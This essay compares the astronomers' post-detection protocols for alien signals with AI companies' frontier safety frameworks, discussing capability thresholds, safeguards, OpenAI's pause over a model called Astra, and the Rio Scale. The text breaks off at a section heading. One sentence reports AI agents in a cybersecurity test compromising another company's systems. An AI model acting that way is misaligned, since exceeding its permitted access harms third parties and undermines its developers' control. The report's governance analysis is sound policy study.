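# Precommitted response protocols for dangerous AI capabilities: lessons from the search for alien intelligence

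## The two kinds of detection, and why responses are written in advance

A response protocol is a written plan for what people will do if a particular event happens: who checks the finding, who hears about it, what has to wait, and who may act. Precommitment means limiting one's future choices in advance, so that the plan still goes ahead even when that requires sacrifices. Astronomers who search for alien intelligence have had a protocol since 1989. Companies that build the most capable AI systems began publishing theirs in September 2023.

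Astronomers and AI developers both have to design rules for a finding that they can describe only roughly in advance, and that would matter to far more people than the few who make it. No candidate signal has turned out to be alien, so astronomers have spent more than thirty years refining rules for an event that has not happened. AI developers have had rules for three years and have already acted on them several times.

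### What astronomers look for

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, consists mostly of listening with radio telescopes. Researchers look for technosignatures, which the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) defines as observable evidence of technology that extraterrestrial beings built or used. Laser light or an artefact would count, but the classic target is a narrow-band radio signal. Natural sources tend to spread their radio energy over a wide range of frequencies, so a signal confined to a narrow range is evidence of a transmitter.

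Such a signal might carry very little information. *How to Respond to a SETI Detection*, by the radio astronomer Ray Norris (2004), ranks possible detections by how much information they contain, from an encyclopaedic broadcast down to a bare tone with no message. Astronomers could learn from such a tone that a transmitter exists and something about the level of technology behind it.

Even the bare tone would raise questions of authority that more data on the signal could not settle. Michael Michaud's *Ten Decisions That Could Shake the World* examines the choices that a detection would force on policymakers, including who gets access to the signal and who speaks for the Earth. Michaud, who had chaired an Academy subcommittee on these issues, pointed out that no law or intergovernmental agreement covers a reply. Anyone with a suitable transmitter may send one. Norris reported that some researchers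 believe any transmission exposes humankind to a small but finite risk, and that a few scientists should not accept that risk on everyone's behalf.

The astronomers' answer is the First Protocol, a declaration that the Academy adopted in 1989 and revised in 2010 and 2026. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) described the original as a voluntary framework for verification, information sharing and international consultation. It is soft law, meaning written norms that parties expect one another to follow but that no court or state enforces. The 2026 text expressly excludes messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), which is deliberately sending signals to the stars without having detected anyone. The Academy addressed who may decide to send a message from Earth in a separate draft from the 1990s, the Second Protocol.

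### What AI developers look for

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Its developers train it on very large amounts of data rather than specifying its abilities one by one, so they have to find out afterward what it can do. This is why discovering a dangerous ability resembles a detection.

Testers use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could do or enable serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. They therefore use elicitation, which means giving the model tools, better prompts or further training until it performs as well as it can. They then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability, defined in advance, at which stronger safeguards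 or a halt should follow. Safeguards lower the risk from a capable model, and include filters against misuse, restricted access, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards. It is built from if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". In an example from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. Twelve companies had published such policies when METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine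 of the twelve policies included capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development.

OpenAI had to act on one of these commitments in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

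On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the past few days had shown large advances in an upcoming model called Astra. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI believed that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model on September 3 with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened protections.

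The trigger here was a failure to rule something out, which is a much lower standard than proof. It led to a hold (a rule that a stated action must wait until a stated condition is met) that covered only the work that fell short of the new security bar. OpenAI itself made the finding and decided when the safeguards were good enough, a judgement it published 25 days after the first announcement.

### Reasons for deciding in advance

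The most obvious reason to write responses in advance is lack of time, though it takes a different form in each field. Norris expected intense media interest and pressure on the scientists to make a thoughtful decision difficult, so he concluded that the plans had to exist beforehand. He also thought that any candidate signal that survived an observatory's own first checks would probably leak. But he saw no hurry to reply, since a message to a civilization many light-years away takes many years to arrive. Astronomers have to rush only in the first hours and days, when they must check the signal and tell people about it. In the Astra case, OpenAI went from test results to a conclusion within days, and by then its own staff were already working with the model.

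Another reason to write responses in advance is that those who control news of a detection may have an interest in withholding it. Michaud warned that officials might delay or limit the news of a detection made under a government contract, and that a private organization might claim legal rights to the information and perhaps even try to patent it. He did not accept the common assumption that such a secret would inevitably leak. With AI, the conflict of interest is more ordinary, because the company that runs the evaluation also hopes to sell the model. Bengio and colleagues noted the argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment. Competition adds to the problem. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong mitigations, the developers with the weakest protections would set the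 pace. A rule written early may help a company resist the temptation to ignore a worrying result, but it does much less to restrain competitors who never adopted it.

There is also a case for acting before anyone knows who will gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the United States and China, which could agree now that whichever wins a race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. It argues that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a party than a 20% chance of all of it. The average share is the same either way, so this holds only if the party cares more about securing its first fifth than about adding the last, which seems a fair description of most states. Once one side has won, sharing would mean giving up most of what it holds and getting nothing in return. The two sides therefore have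 to agree before the race is decided, and the agreement has to bind the winner.

The argument suits astronomers rather well, because no observatory knows in advance whether it will be the one to find a signal. It suits AI developers less well, because the leading companies already have a fair idea of who is ahead, and a company that expects to win has less reason to trade a likely victory for a share.

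But a rule written in advance may be the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which mitigations will then be enough. The astronomers have dealt with the same difficulty by treating their protocol as what Garrett and colleagues call a "living document" and revising it as search methods and the media changed. That seems sensible for a text about good practice, but it weakens a promise meant to bind its author, since a company free to revise its rule can also loosen it just before it would apply.

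### Two proposals to borrow from SETI

In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, Daniel Castro proposed a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, though Castro uses the term for superintelligent AI. The institute would build consensus on the signs of AGI, how to test for it, and what researchers should do if they found it. Companies and universities could voluntarily report their results, and whistleblowers could report researchers who hid theirs. Castro also hoped the United States and China would cooperate, following the precedent of SETI research during the Cold War.

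His motive was largely to hold off regulation. He wrote after activists had called for a six-month pause on AI research, and he thought that an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency would lead to heavy restrictions before anyone knew whether AGI was possible. He saw both hostile aliens and hostile superintelligence as hypothetical, unprovable and potentially catastrophic, and thought that fear of superintelligence should not paralyze AI policy when fear of aliens does not paralyze space policy. The weak point is his assumption that the models of the day were not a worry and that a new level of risk management could wait for AGI. OpenAI needed new risk management for Astra because of what the model could do to computer systems, and no one had to decide first whether it was generally intelligent.

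AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik reached a similar idea by starting from the problem of measurement. Their essay appeared in *IEEE Spectrum* in April 2025 as part of *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side*, by Schneier, Sanders and colleagues. They wanted researchers first to define "general" and "intelligence" concretely enough to look for them, as SETI researchers had settled on narrow-band signals. Researchers would then design new tests, because tests made for humans can mislead. A machine might score very high on an IQ test and still fail much simpler tasks. The last step would be to create internationally recognized protocols for AGI, modelled on SETI's emphasis on validation, transparency and international cooperation.

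Begoli and Sadovnik acknowledged that the analogy "can go only so far". People will make AGI and will probably watch it emerge over years or decades, whereas nobody controls whether aliens exist, and contact could come very suddenly. Their own first step, agreeing on what general intelligence means, may be the bigger obstacle. Researchers have long failed to agree, and a protocol that depends on a definition could be delayed indefinitely. Thresholds for particular abilities, such as attacking a hardened network, don't require one.

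### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| | Alien signal | Dangerous AI capability | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the thing detected | Nobody on Earth | Usually the company that tests it | No: a developer can halt or alter what it finds |
| Who profits from silence | An agency or organization that wants sole access to the signal | A developer that faces delay or new duties if it reports | Partly: the developer's motive is present at every test |
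| Sudden or gradual | Contact could be sudden, but confirmation may be lengthy | Ability grows by degrees, and someone must judge when it crosses the line | Partly: both begin with ambiguous evidence |
| How often it recurs | No confirmed case | Again and again, as models improve | No: developers can learn from use |
| What waiting costs | Very little, in the case of a reply | Research time, money and ground lost to rivals | No |

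The effect of repeated detections is easy to underrate. OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it was dealing with a possible Critical one. A protocol that is used every few months gets tested and repaired. But following it also means making sacrifices every few months, and people who might keep a difficult promise once may tire of keeping it repeatedly.

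The two fields differ most in how much they lose by waiting. Norris advised taking years to reply to an alien signal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of what far shorter delays involve for a developer. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Astra was only part of the reason, because the two-week pause followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Delay can also harm people outside the company, because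 OpenAI wants defenders to use models like Astra to find and fix security flaws before attackers find them.

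## The astronomers' protocol: how it was drafted and what it says

The International Academy of Astronautics, which adopted the First Protocol, is an independent body of experts from space agencies, universities and industry. It has had a SETI committee since the early 1970s. In *The History of the IAA SETI Permanent Committee*, Walton (2019) placed the drafting in the 1980s, when about 30 searches were running or had finished and NASA was developing a large one. Given this activity, the committee turned to the legal, political and social questions that a signal would raise.

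In 1985 Allan Goodman of Georgetown University proposed a four-step code of conduct for responding to the discovery of alien intelligence. According to Cooper and Hanks's *New SETI Protocols* (2025), it included a public report of the discovery, international consultation, and diplomatic immunity for any visiting aliens. In 1987 John Billingham of NASA, then chair of the SETI committee, called a special meeting on the subject at a congress in Brighton. Michael Michaud, a career US diplomat, compiled the ideas from these discussions into one text. According to IETI's *Who We Are*, the members' page of a group interested in alien contact, he had helped to start talks with the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and to negotiate a US-Soviet agreement on space cooperation in 1987. His background may explain why the declaration resembles a small treaty, with recitals, "parties" and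 a depository, although no government signed it.

Jill Tarter, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, and Michaud edited a collection of papers on what to do after a detection. The journal *Acta Astronautica* published the collection in February 1990. The Academy's *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications* (1996) names the collection and the declaration as the two results of the committee's discussions.

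The guidelines first appeared at a conference in Toronto in October 1988, and the Academy endorsed them the following April. In May 1989, the Christian Science Monitor's *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud* welcomed them as a guard against fraud and serious error. Radar and other human-made interference had already caused false alarms, and the newspaper feared that self-serving claimants would exploit the brief attention a claim would attract. Its emphasis on error fits the declaration, which mostly covers how news of a discovery should spread and has only one principle about sending a reply.

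By the time of Michaud's *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* (1997), five bodies besides the Academy had endorsed the declaration: the International Institute of Space Law, the International Astronautical Federation, the International Astronomical Union, the Committee on Space Research, and a commission of the international union for radio science. In 1992 the Academy asked every organization running radio searches to endorse it. Michaud reported that all but one of the significant search efforts in the United States had adhered to it, but he did not name the exception.

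He also stressed that the declaration was neither a product of the United Nations nor an agreement between governments, and that "adherence to it is entirely voluntary". Inaccurate press reports had led people to mistake it for one or the other. Because adherence was voluntary, the near-complete American adherence is good evidence that searchers agreed on the principles. It is weaker evidence of what they would do under pressure, since signing required almost nothing of an observatory until it found a signal.

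### The nine principles of 1989

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) begins with the discoverer, who may be any individual, research institution or government agency that believes it has found evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence. Before announcing the discovery publicly, the discoverer should check that extraterrestrial intelligence is the most plausible explanation, ahead of natural or human causes. This standard is comparative, so the discoverer does not have to rule out every alternative. If the evidence falls short, the discoverer may still publish it as an unknown phenomenon.

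Next, the discoverer should promptly tell the other parties to the declaration. They can then look for the signal from other sites and set up a network to monitor it continuously, which a single radio telescope usually cannot do because the Earth's rotation carries the source out of view. None of the parties should announce anything publicly until they know whether the evidence is credible. The discoverer should also inform the relevant national authorities. This duty is in the same principle as the rule against public announcements, so a government could well hear the news before the public does.

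Once the evidence appears credible, the discoverer should tell astronomers everywhere through the Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams, the International Astronomical Union's service for urgent notices. The discoverer should also inform the UN Secretary-General and, at the same time, send the data to seven international bodies. The drafters based the notice to the Secretary-General on Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, under which states report on their space activities. They were therefore asking astronomers to accept voluntarily a duty that the treaty imposes on states.

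The news should then go to the public promptly, openly and widely, and the discoverer has the privilege of making the first announcement. This is the only reward the protocol offers, and it seems well chosen, because an astronomer who shares an unannounced signal with rival observatories risks losing the credit for it. The privilege reduces that risk, provided the rivals respect it.

Under two of the principles, scientists should have access to all the data they need to confirm the detection, and the discoverer should store the records permanently. Another principle protects the signal's radio frequency from interference. The parties should notify the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates use of the radio spectrum. The head may then use a weekly circular to ask users to minimize their transmissions on that frequency. The declaration's wording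 varied slightly even at the start. The version that a commission of the International Astronomical Union printed after Tarter's *Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence by Radio Observations* has a shorter frequency clause and omits the ITU from the list of bodies that should be told of the discovery.

Under the eighth principle, nobody should reply until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place. The drafters left the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement, and the Academy's attempt to write one, the Second Protocol, never got past a draft. The last principle makes the SETI committee responsible for keeping the procedures under review, and provides for an international committee of experts if credible evidence appears.

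At most of these steps, the discoverer decides whether the evidence is good enough to go on to the next. OpenAI likewise judged its own findings about Astra, but the astronomers' protocol at least involves other observatories before any announcement.

### The text in 1989, 2010 and 2026

In Prague on September 30, 2010, the Academy's SETI group unanimously adopted a shorter version, which appears online as the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*. Two days later the SETI League (2010), a membership group of amateur and professional searchers, announced that it was the first organization to sign. It welcomed the revision because the internet had changed how scientists collaborate. The third version is dated June 1, 2026.

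| | 1989 | 2010 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adheres | "Parties"; the Academy circulates a list of them every year | Voluntary signatories; the Academy keeps a list | No signatories; the principles guide anyone taking part in SETI |
| Subject | A signal or other evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence | The same | Technosignatures of all kinds, but not unidentified phenomena in the Earth's atmosphere |
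| Verification | The discoverer checks, then other parties observe from other sites | The discoverer works with other investigators, whether or not they have signed | Ideally several facilities and more than one organization, with different instruments and methods |
| Before confirmation | No public announcement by the discoverer or other parties | No duty to disclose checks, and no premature disclosure | No duty to disclose checks, but updates may be necessary to dispel rumours |
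| National authorities | The discoverer should inform them | No mention | No mention |
| After confirmation | Notice to astronomers, the UN Secretary-General, seven bodies and the public | Full report to the public, scientists and the Secretary-General | The same, plus a peer-reviewed report to a long list of scientific, legal and UN bodies |
| First announcement | The discoverer's privilege | No mention | The discoverer or institution should have the opportunity |
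| Data | Open access to what confirmation requires; permanent storage | The same | Also analysis code, tamper-proof records and at least two storage sites in different places |
| Frequency | Notice to the ITU and a possible special conference | International agreement through the ITU's extraordinary procedures | The same as 2010 |
| Reply | None until consultations have taken place | None by signatories "without first seeking guidance and consent" from a body such as the UN | None pending the outcome of consultations through the UN and other bodies |
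| Expert group | To form after credible evidence appears | A standing task group | A standing subcommittee that includes law, ethics, social science and communications |
| Safety of researchers | No mention | No mention | Institutions should protect them, and individuals may decline to deal with the media |

The rule on silence has loosened. In 1989 the discoverer and all the other parties were not supposed to announce anything while they checked. The 2010 revisers kept a bar on premature disclosure but also told scientists to answer journalists promptly and honestly, which would be awkward if a journalist asked about a candidate signal. The Academy's 2026 text drops the bar. Scientists may talk about their checks but don't have to. They should label speculation as speculation, and if a candidate they have already reported turns out not to be alien, they should promptly say so. The norm among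 SETI researchers may still be stricter than the wording. Michael Garrett, the radio astronomer who chairs the SETI committee and led the revision, told Cooper and Hanks that nobody should announce a detection before it has been independently verified.

Under the 2026 text, discoverers should report a confirmed detection promptly and their verification report should be peer-reviewed, but the text does not specify which comes first. Cooper and Hanks took it to mean that the public should hear only after peer review. Because peer review can take months, two observatories could follow the same principle and announce at very different times.

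Signatures had a practical use in 1989, because the list of parties was also the list of people to tell first. The 2010 revisers opened verification to investigators who had not signed, so the two lists were no longer the same. About 45 people attended the committee's October 2024 meeting in Milan, in person or online. *Chair's Notes* (Garrett, 2024) records a general feeling at the meeting that asking individuals or institutes to sign might not be appropriate or realistic. Some also suggested that the text should describe best practice without being too prescriptive. The drafting group decided to treat the principles as what Garrett and colleagues call the collective responsibility of the SETI community.

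There is a reasonable case for leaving out signatures. Garrett told Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that the discoverer will probably be someone looking for something else in astronomical data. Such a person would never have signed anything, and would need advice more than a reminder of a promise. But without signatures, nobody can count adherents as Michaud did, or show that a particular observatory broke its word. Because nobody could enforce the signatures, signatories mainly risked their reputations, and the new text reduces that risk.

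The wording on replies, by contrast, has become stricter. Read literally, the 1989 rule required only that consultations take place, so someone who consulted, heard objections and transmitted anyway would have complied. In 2010 the signatories agreed to seek consent as well as guidance, which comes closer to a veto but applies only to those who signed. The 2026 hold on replies applies to everyone and lasts until the consultations have an outcome.

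According to Garrett and colleagues, the October 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 text, and the August 2025 draft offered softer alternatives for discussion. The September 2025 draft has the wording that the Academy adopted. As in 1989, the drafters left the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement. Until somebody writes that agreement, under the rule, astronomers must wait for a process that does not exist, with no set end to the wait.

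The drafters made the other additions because the search and its audience had changed so much. They widened the subject from radio signals to technosignatures in general, but had more trouble deciding how close to the ground it should extend. Some committee members, including the astronomer Avi Loeb, wanted the text to cover UFOs. Cooper reports that Garrett settled the argument by limiting the text to phenomena more than 100 kilometres above the ground, which would include an alien probe elsewhere in the solar system.

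The provisions on safety are new too. The Academy's press release, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), mentions harassment, intense media pressure and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to abuse). Under the declaration, scientists may refuse to engage with the media, including social media, but should do their best to ensure that their institution keeps the public informed. Institutions should respond to reasonable requests from news organizations and social media platforms. The drafters left the details to future guidelines and a code of conduct.

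### The revision of 2022 to 2026

The committee had been unhappy with the 2010 text for some time. *A Report on The IAA Permanent SETI Committee's Review* (2018), which describes a review begun in September 2017, criticizes the 2010 revisers for not addressing the internet and social media. In 2022 the committee made updating the text a high priority. *Revising the SETI Post-Detection Protocols for the 2020s and Beyond* (Oliver, Denning and colleagues, 2023) cites false alarms that had shown how information now travels, and the growing power of the searches. Garrett gave Cooper and Hanks a blunter reason, which was that many groups without a background in SETI were discussing the subject and the committee did not want other people telling it how to do its work.

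Besides Garrett, the main drafters were the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, the lawyer Leslie Tennen and the communication specialist Carol Oliver. At the end of April 2025 they sent a draft to the committee's members and gave them three weeks to comment. About 15% of the roughly 90 members commented, or around 14 people. The drafters used ChatGPT to help organize and summarize the comments.

For the second round, in August 2025, Garrett and colleagues invited over 350 people, adding early-career researchers, space lawyers and others from outside the committee. Thirty responded, fewer than one in ten. Of the 27 who gave the draft an overall rating, more than 70% gave it at least 8 out of 10. The Academy's press release later said the process had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners, but that is roughly the number invited. People who liked the draft may also have been more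 willing to respond. The consultation was a reasonable way to find faults in the wording, but it cannot show that the wider community agrees with the result.

The committee voted online in December 2025 and January 2026, with a simple majority of votes cast enough for approval. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports a very high approval rate among those who voted. The Academy's trustees then adopted the text.

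### The post-detection committee and the St Andrews Hub

The 1989 drafters expected to assemble an expert committee only after credible evidence was found, with the Academy keeping a list of willing members until then. The Academy went further and created a standing group, the SETI Post-Detection Committee, chaired by Norris. Under the Academy's February 2000 *Terms of reference of the SETI Post-Detection Committee*, scientists and engineers would be available at any time to advise on a possible signal and would travel to the observatory if needed. The organization that made the detection would pay.

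Norris gave the group the tasks of preparing for a detection, helping to judge whether one was credible, coordinating the follow-up, and advising the media and others. According to the Academy's *The SETI Post-Detection Committee*, the group would get involved only after an internationally recognized scientific institution had supported the claim. This rule would have spared the group many baseless reports, but a lone discoverer would have had to find support elsewhere first. Norris was still looking for members with expertise in law, media and cryptography.

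The group's future was uncertain by October 2002. The Academy's *Subcommittee on Post-Detection Science and Technology* (2002) lists the group's formal status as an agenda item for a meeting in Houston that month. A new subcommittee later replaced the group, with the physicist Paul Davies as chair and Carol Oliver as deputy. According to the Academy's *SETI Post-Detection*, the new subcommittee's terms called for an interdisciplinary membership. Its membership list from February 2008 has 22 names, including the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter, the astronomer Martin Rees and William Stoeger of the Vatican Observatory.

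The 2010 text refers to a group of this kind as already established, but it seems to have lapsed by 2022. The committee's notes from 2021 mention frustration at the difficulty of making progress on post-detection work within the Academy. According to the Academy's 2022 notes, further progress would require setting up a subcommittee or working group. This part of the protocol has been hard to sustain, perhaps because a group that advises on detections needs people to stay involved, unlike the data rules, and has little for them to do while there are no detections.

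Under the 2026 text, the SETI committee "will maintain" a post-detection subcommittee with experts in science, law, ethics, social science and communications. The subcommittee did not yet exist on June 5, when the Academy's press release listed establishing it among the next steps. Filling it was also difficult because delays to the Academy's new rules for its committees were preventing the appointment of new members, as Garrett (2025) reported in *Notes from the Chair*. He expected a solution within a year. He also reported that Denning saw a need for more interdisciplinary expertise. Members at the meeting he described strongly supported adding a contact email address to the declaration. The final version links to an online contact form instead, a small but useful addition for astronomers who find something strange and don't know the committee exists.

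Meanwhile, some of the same people had begun working at the SETI Post-Detection Hub, which opened at the University of St Andrews in Scotland in late 2022. The Hub is an initiative of the UK SETI Research Network, and its joint hosts include Durham Law School and the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics. Its chair, John Elliott, had been on the Academy's 2008 list. In *SETI Post-Detection Futures*, Genevieve, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025) counted 46 members and endorsers and described work well beyond announcing a signal, including scenario planning, studies of how the public might react, and research on science fiction as a record of how people imagine first contact.

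They also want training for early-career researchers and a global response network that stays ready for a detection across time zones. This would take money and would be far more than the Academy's volunteers have managed so far. Their paper is partly a request for NASA funding. The Hub has no formal role in the 2026 protocol, but the Academy has promised to work with interdisciplinary groups studying the same questions. Denning and Oliver, who helped draft the protocol, are also members of the Hub.

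## Deciding what counts as a detection or a crossed threshold

A response protocol takes effect only when somebody decides that its trigger has been met. The protocol may never start if the trigger is too strict, or may start so often that people stop taking it seriously if the trigger is too loose.

Astronomers use "detection" to mean that a signal rose above a preset noise level, but most other people take it to mean a discovery. In *Rio 2.0*, Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018) therefore asked SETI researchers to adopt five labels. A signal is speculative when one group has analysed it using one instrument, unverified when more than one group has analysed the data, and verified when independent equipment has measured it too. It becomes a candidate once researchers have shown that their instruments did not produce it, and a discovery only when they attribute it to alien intelligence with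 high confidence. Under these definitions, the first pulsars and quasars were candidates until astronomers found natural explanations for them.

### The Rio Scale

These labels describe how far the checking has gone, but not how much the signal would matter. For that, astronomers have the Rio Scale, which Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed at a congress in Rio de Janeiro in 2000, borrowing from a scale for asteroid impacts. The Academy's SETI committee adopted it in 2002. The web page for the IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *Rio Scale* still gives a 2003 revision as the current one. The formula is:

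R = Q × δ

Q rates how consequential the signal would be if it were alien, and δ is the probability that it is. R normally runs from 0 to 10.

In the original version, scorers chose δ from only five values and tended to rank signals higher than most SETI researchers thought they deserved. By 2018, researchers had largely stopped using the scale. Forgan and colleagues kept the formula and replaced the questions. Q now depends on distance, the prospects for communication, and whether the sender knows about humanity. A source in the solar system earns 4 points, and one in another galaxy earns none. Active two-way communication earns another 4, and a signal we can merely understand earns 2. A message meant specifically for us adds 2, and a signal loses a point if its sender seems to be extinct.

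To work out δ, the scorer gives up to 10 points for each of three things. A is for whether the phenomenon really happened and how often others have observed it. B is for how confident experts are that the instrument did not cause it, and C is for how confident they are that neither nature nor human technology did. The scorer then calculates:

J = A + B + C − 20

δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)

J is logarithmic, so each two-point increase multiplies the probability by ten. A J of 10 means certainty, 8 means a 10% chance and 6 means a 1% chance.

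Fast radio bursts are very strange radio signals from other galaxies, and some astronomers have suggested that aliens might produce them. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2019) scored them in *Rebuttal to "Deconstructing the Rio Scale"*. They gave the bursts 9 for A and 10 for B, because the bursts were clearly real and no instrument had caused them, but only 4 for C, because they were probably natural. So J is 3, and δ is 10^(−3.5), or about 0.0003. With Q at 2, R is about 0.0006, which a journalist can report as zero.

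The 2 for Q is harder to reproduce. The published questions give no points for a source so far away, so a scorer could reach 2 only by assuming that we can understand the bursts or that someone aimed them at us. Either assumption makes no practical difference here because δ is so small, but it could change the score a good deal for a more credible signal.

In *Deconstructing the Rio Scale*, the social scientist Traphagan (2019) argued that the scale was not a robust way to assess or communicate the importance of contact and that nobody should use it to inform the public. In their rebuttal, Forgan and colleagues readily agreed that the verbal descriptions attached to the scores were subjective. For instance, a Q of 10 means that "everyday life on the Earth will change forever". But they replied that journalists want scientists' own opinions of how important a finding is, and they thought that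 zero might be the most useful score because it lets scientists dismiss a hoax quickly.

The scale seems well suited to calming people down, but it would make a poor trigger for a protocol. Forgan and colleagues ran every possible combination of answers and found a median R of about 0.00005. By their account, no signal had ever scored above 1. Suppose astronomers picked up a signal from the nearest star that seemed to be addressed to us, that we could answer within 20 years, and that had a 1% chance of being alien. Q would be 8 and R would be 0.08, which rounds to 0, a score the scale labels "Nil". Most governments would probably want to know about such a signal. Publishing Q and δ along with R, as Forgan and colleagues recommend, would at least let people see when a low R combines a high Q with a low δ.

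The First Protocol does not tie any duty to a Rio score or any other number. Under the 2026 text of the International Academy of Astronautics, discoverers should report their conclusion once the other investigators agree on it and the degree of certainty is "judged by the discoverers to be credible". That standard may be enough for announcing a discovery, but it gives astronomers little help in deciding how much effort a doubtful signal deserves.

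In *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, Szocik and Loeb (2026) argue that an object's level on the Loeb Scale, which grades unusual objects from outside the solar system, can help astronomers decide whether to make further observations. Those observations should be able to distinguish between competing explanations, and their expected scientific value should justify their cost. They may be warranted even when there is little evidence that the object is artificial, because the chance to gather better evidence may not last.

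### How AI companies word their thresholds

AI companies attach safeguards to their thresholds but seldom put the thresholds in numbers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 definitions quoted by METR, the High level means abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical means a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In a separate May 2026 document explaining how its practices fit new laws, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

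Google DeepMind first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. It then defines a critical capability level as the minimum capability a model would need to cause such harm. Version 3.0 of its framework, the one in METR's comparison, has levels for misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

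Anthropic's July 2026 policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The misalignment threshold depends partly on an AI system's abilities, but also on how heavily people rely on it and whether it has extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access, without any further training.

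| Threshold | Operative words | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | "double the rate of progress" | How fast progress would be without AI's help |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | How much help, and to how many novices |
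| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and how hardened |
| Google DeepMind, first level for weapons of mass destruction | more "expected harm at severe scale" | How likely the harm is, as well as what the model can do |

Anthropic's weapons threshold in the table depends on whether a model helps "significantly". If novices with the model did somewhat better in a trial than novices without it, two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the model had helped significantly.

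For automated research, Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be about 81-fold in a year. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the increase.

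Even this threshold leaves a lot to judgement. Once AI is doing much of the research, Anthropic has to estimate how fast people would have gone without it, because nobody can observe that. The threshold also applies if Anthropic only expects a doubling. This lets the company respond before the speed-up arrives, but a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

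OpenAI's threshold for biology is less precise. A post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that it could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a biological or chemical threat or to one that enables all novices to do so, a 10,000-fold difference. The post also said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high". Less than a year and a half after publishing that definition, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met it, so developers may need to work out a response even for thresholds that seem remote.

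OpenAI's biology threshold has the advantage of a fixed baseline, since a model's help must be meaningful relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with a world without generative AI. Without a fixed baseline, each new model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total increase could be very large without any model crossing the threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, raised a related worry about companies that measure their risk relative to competitors, since the whole industry could then lower its standards together.

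### Risk, computing power and incidents as triggers

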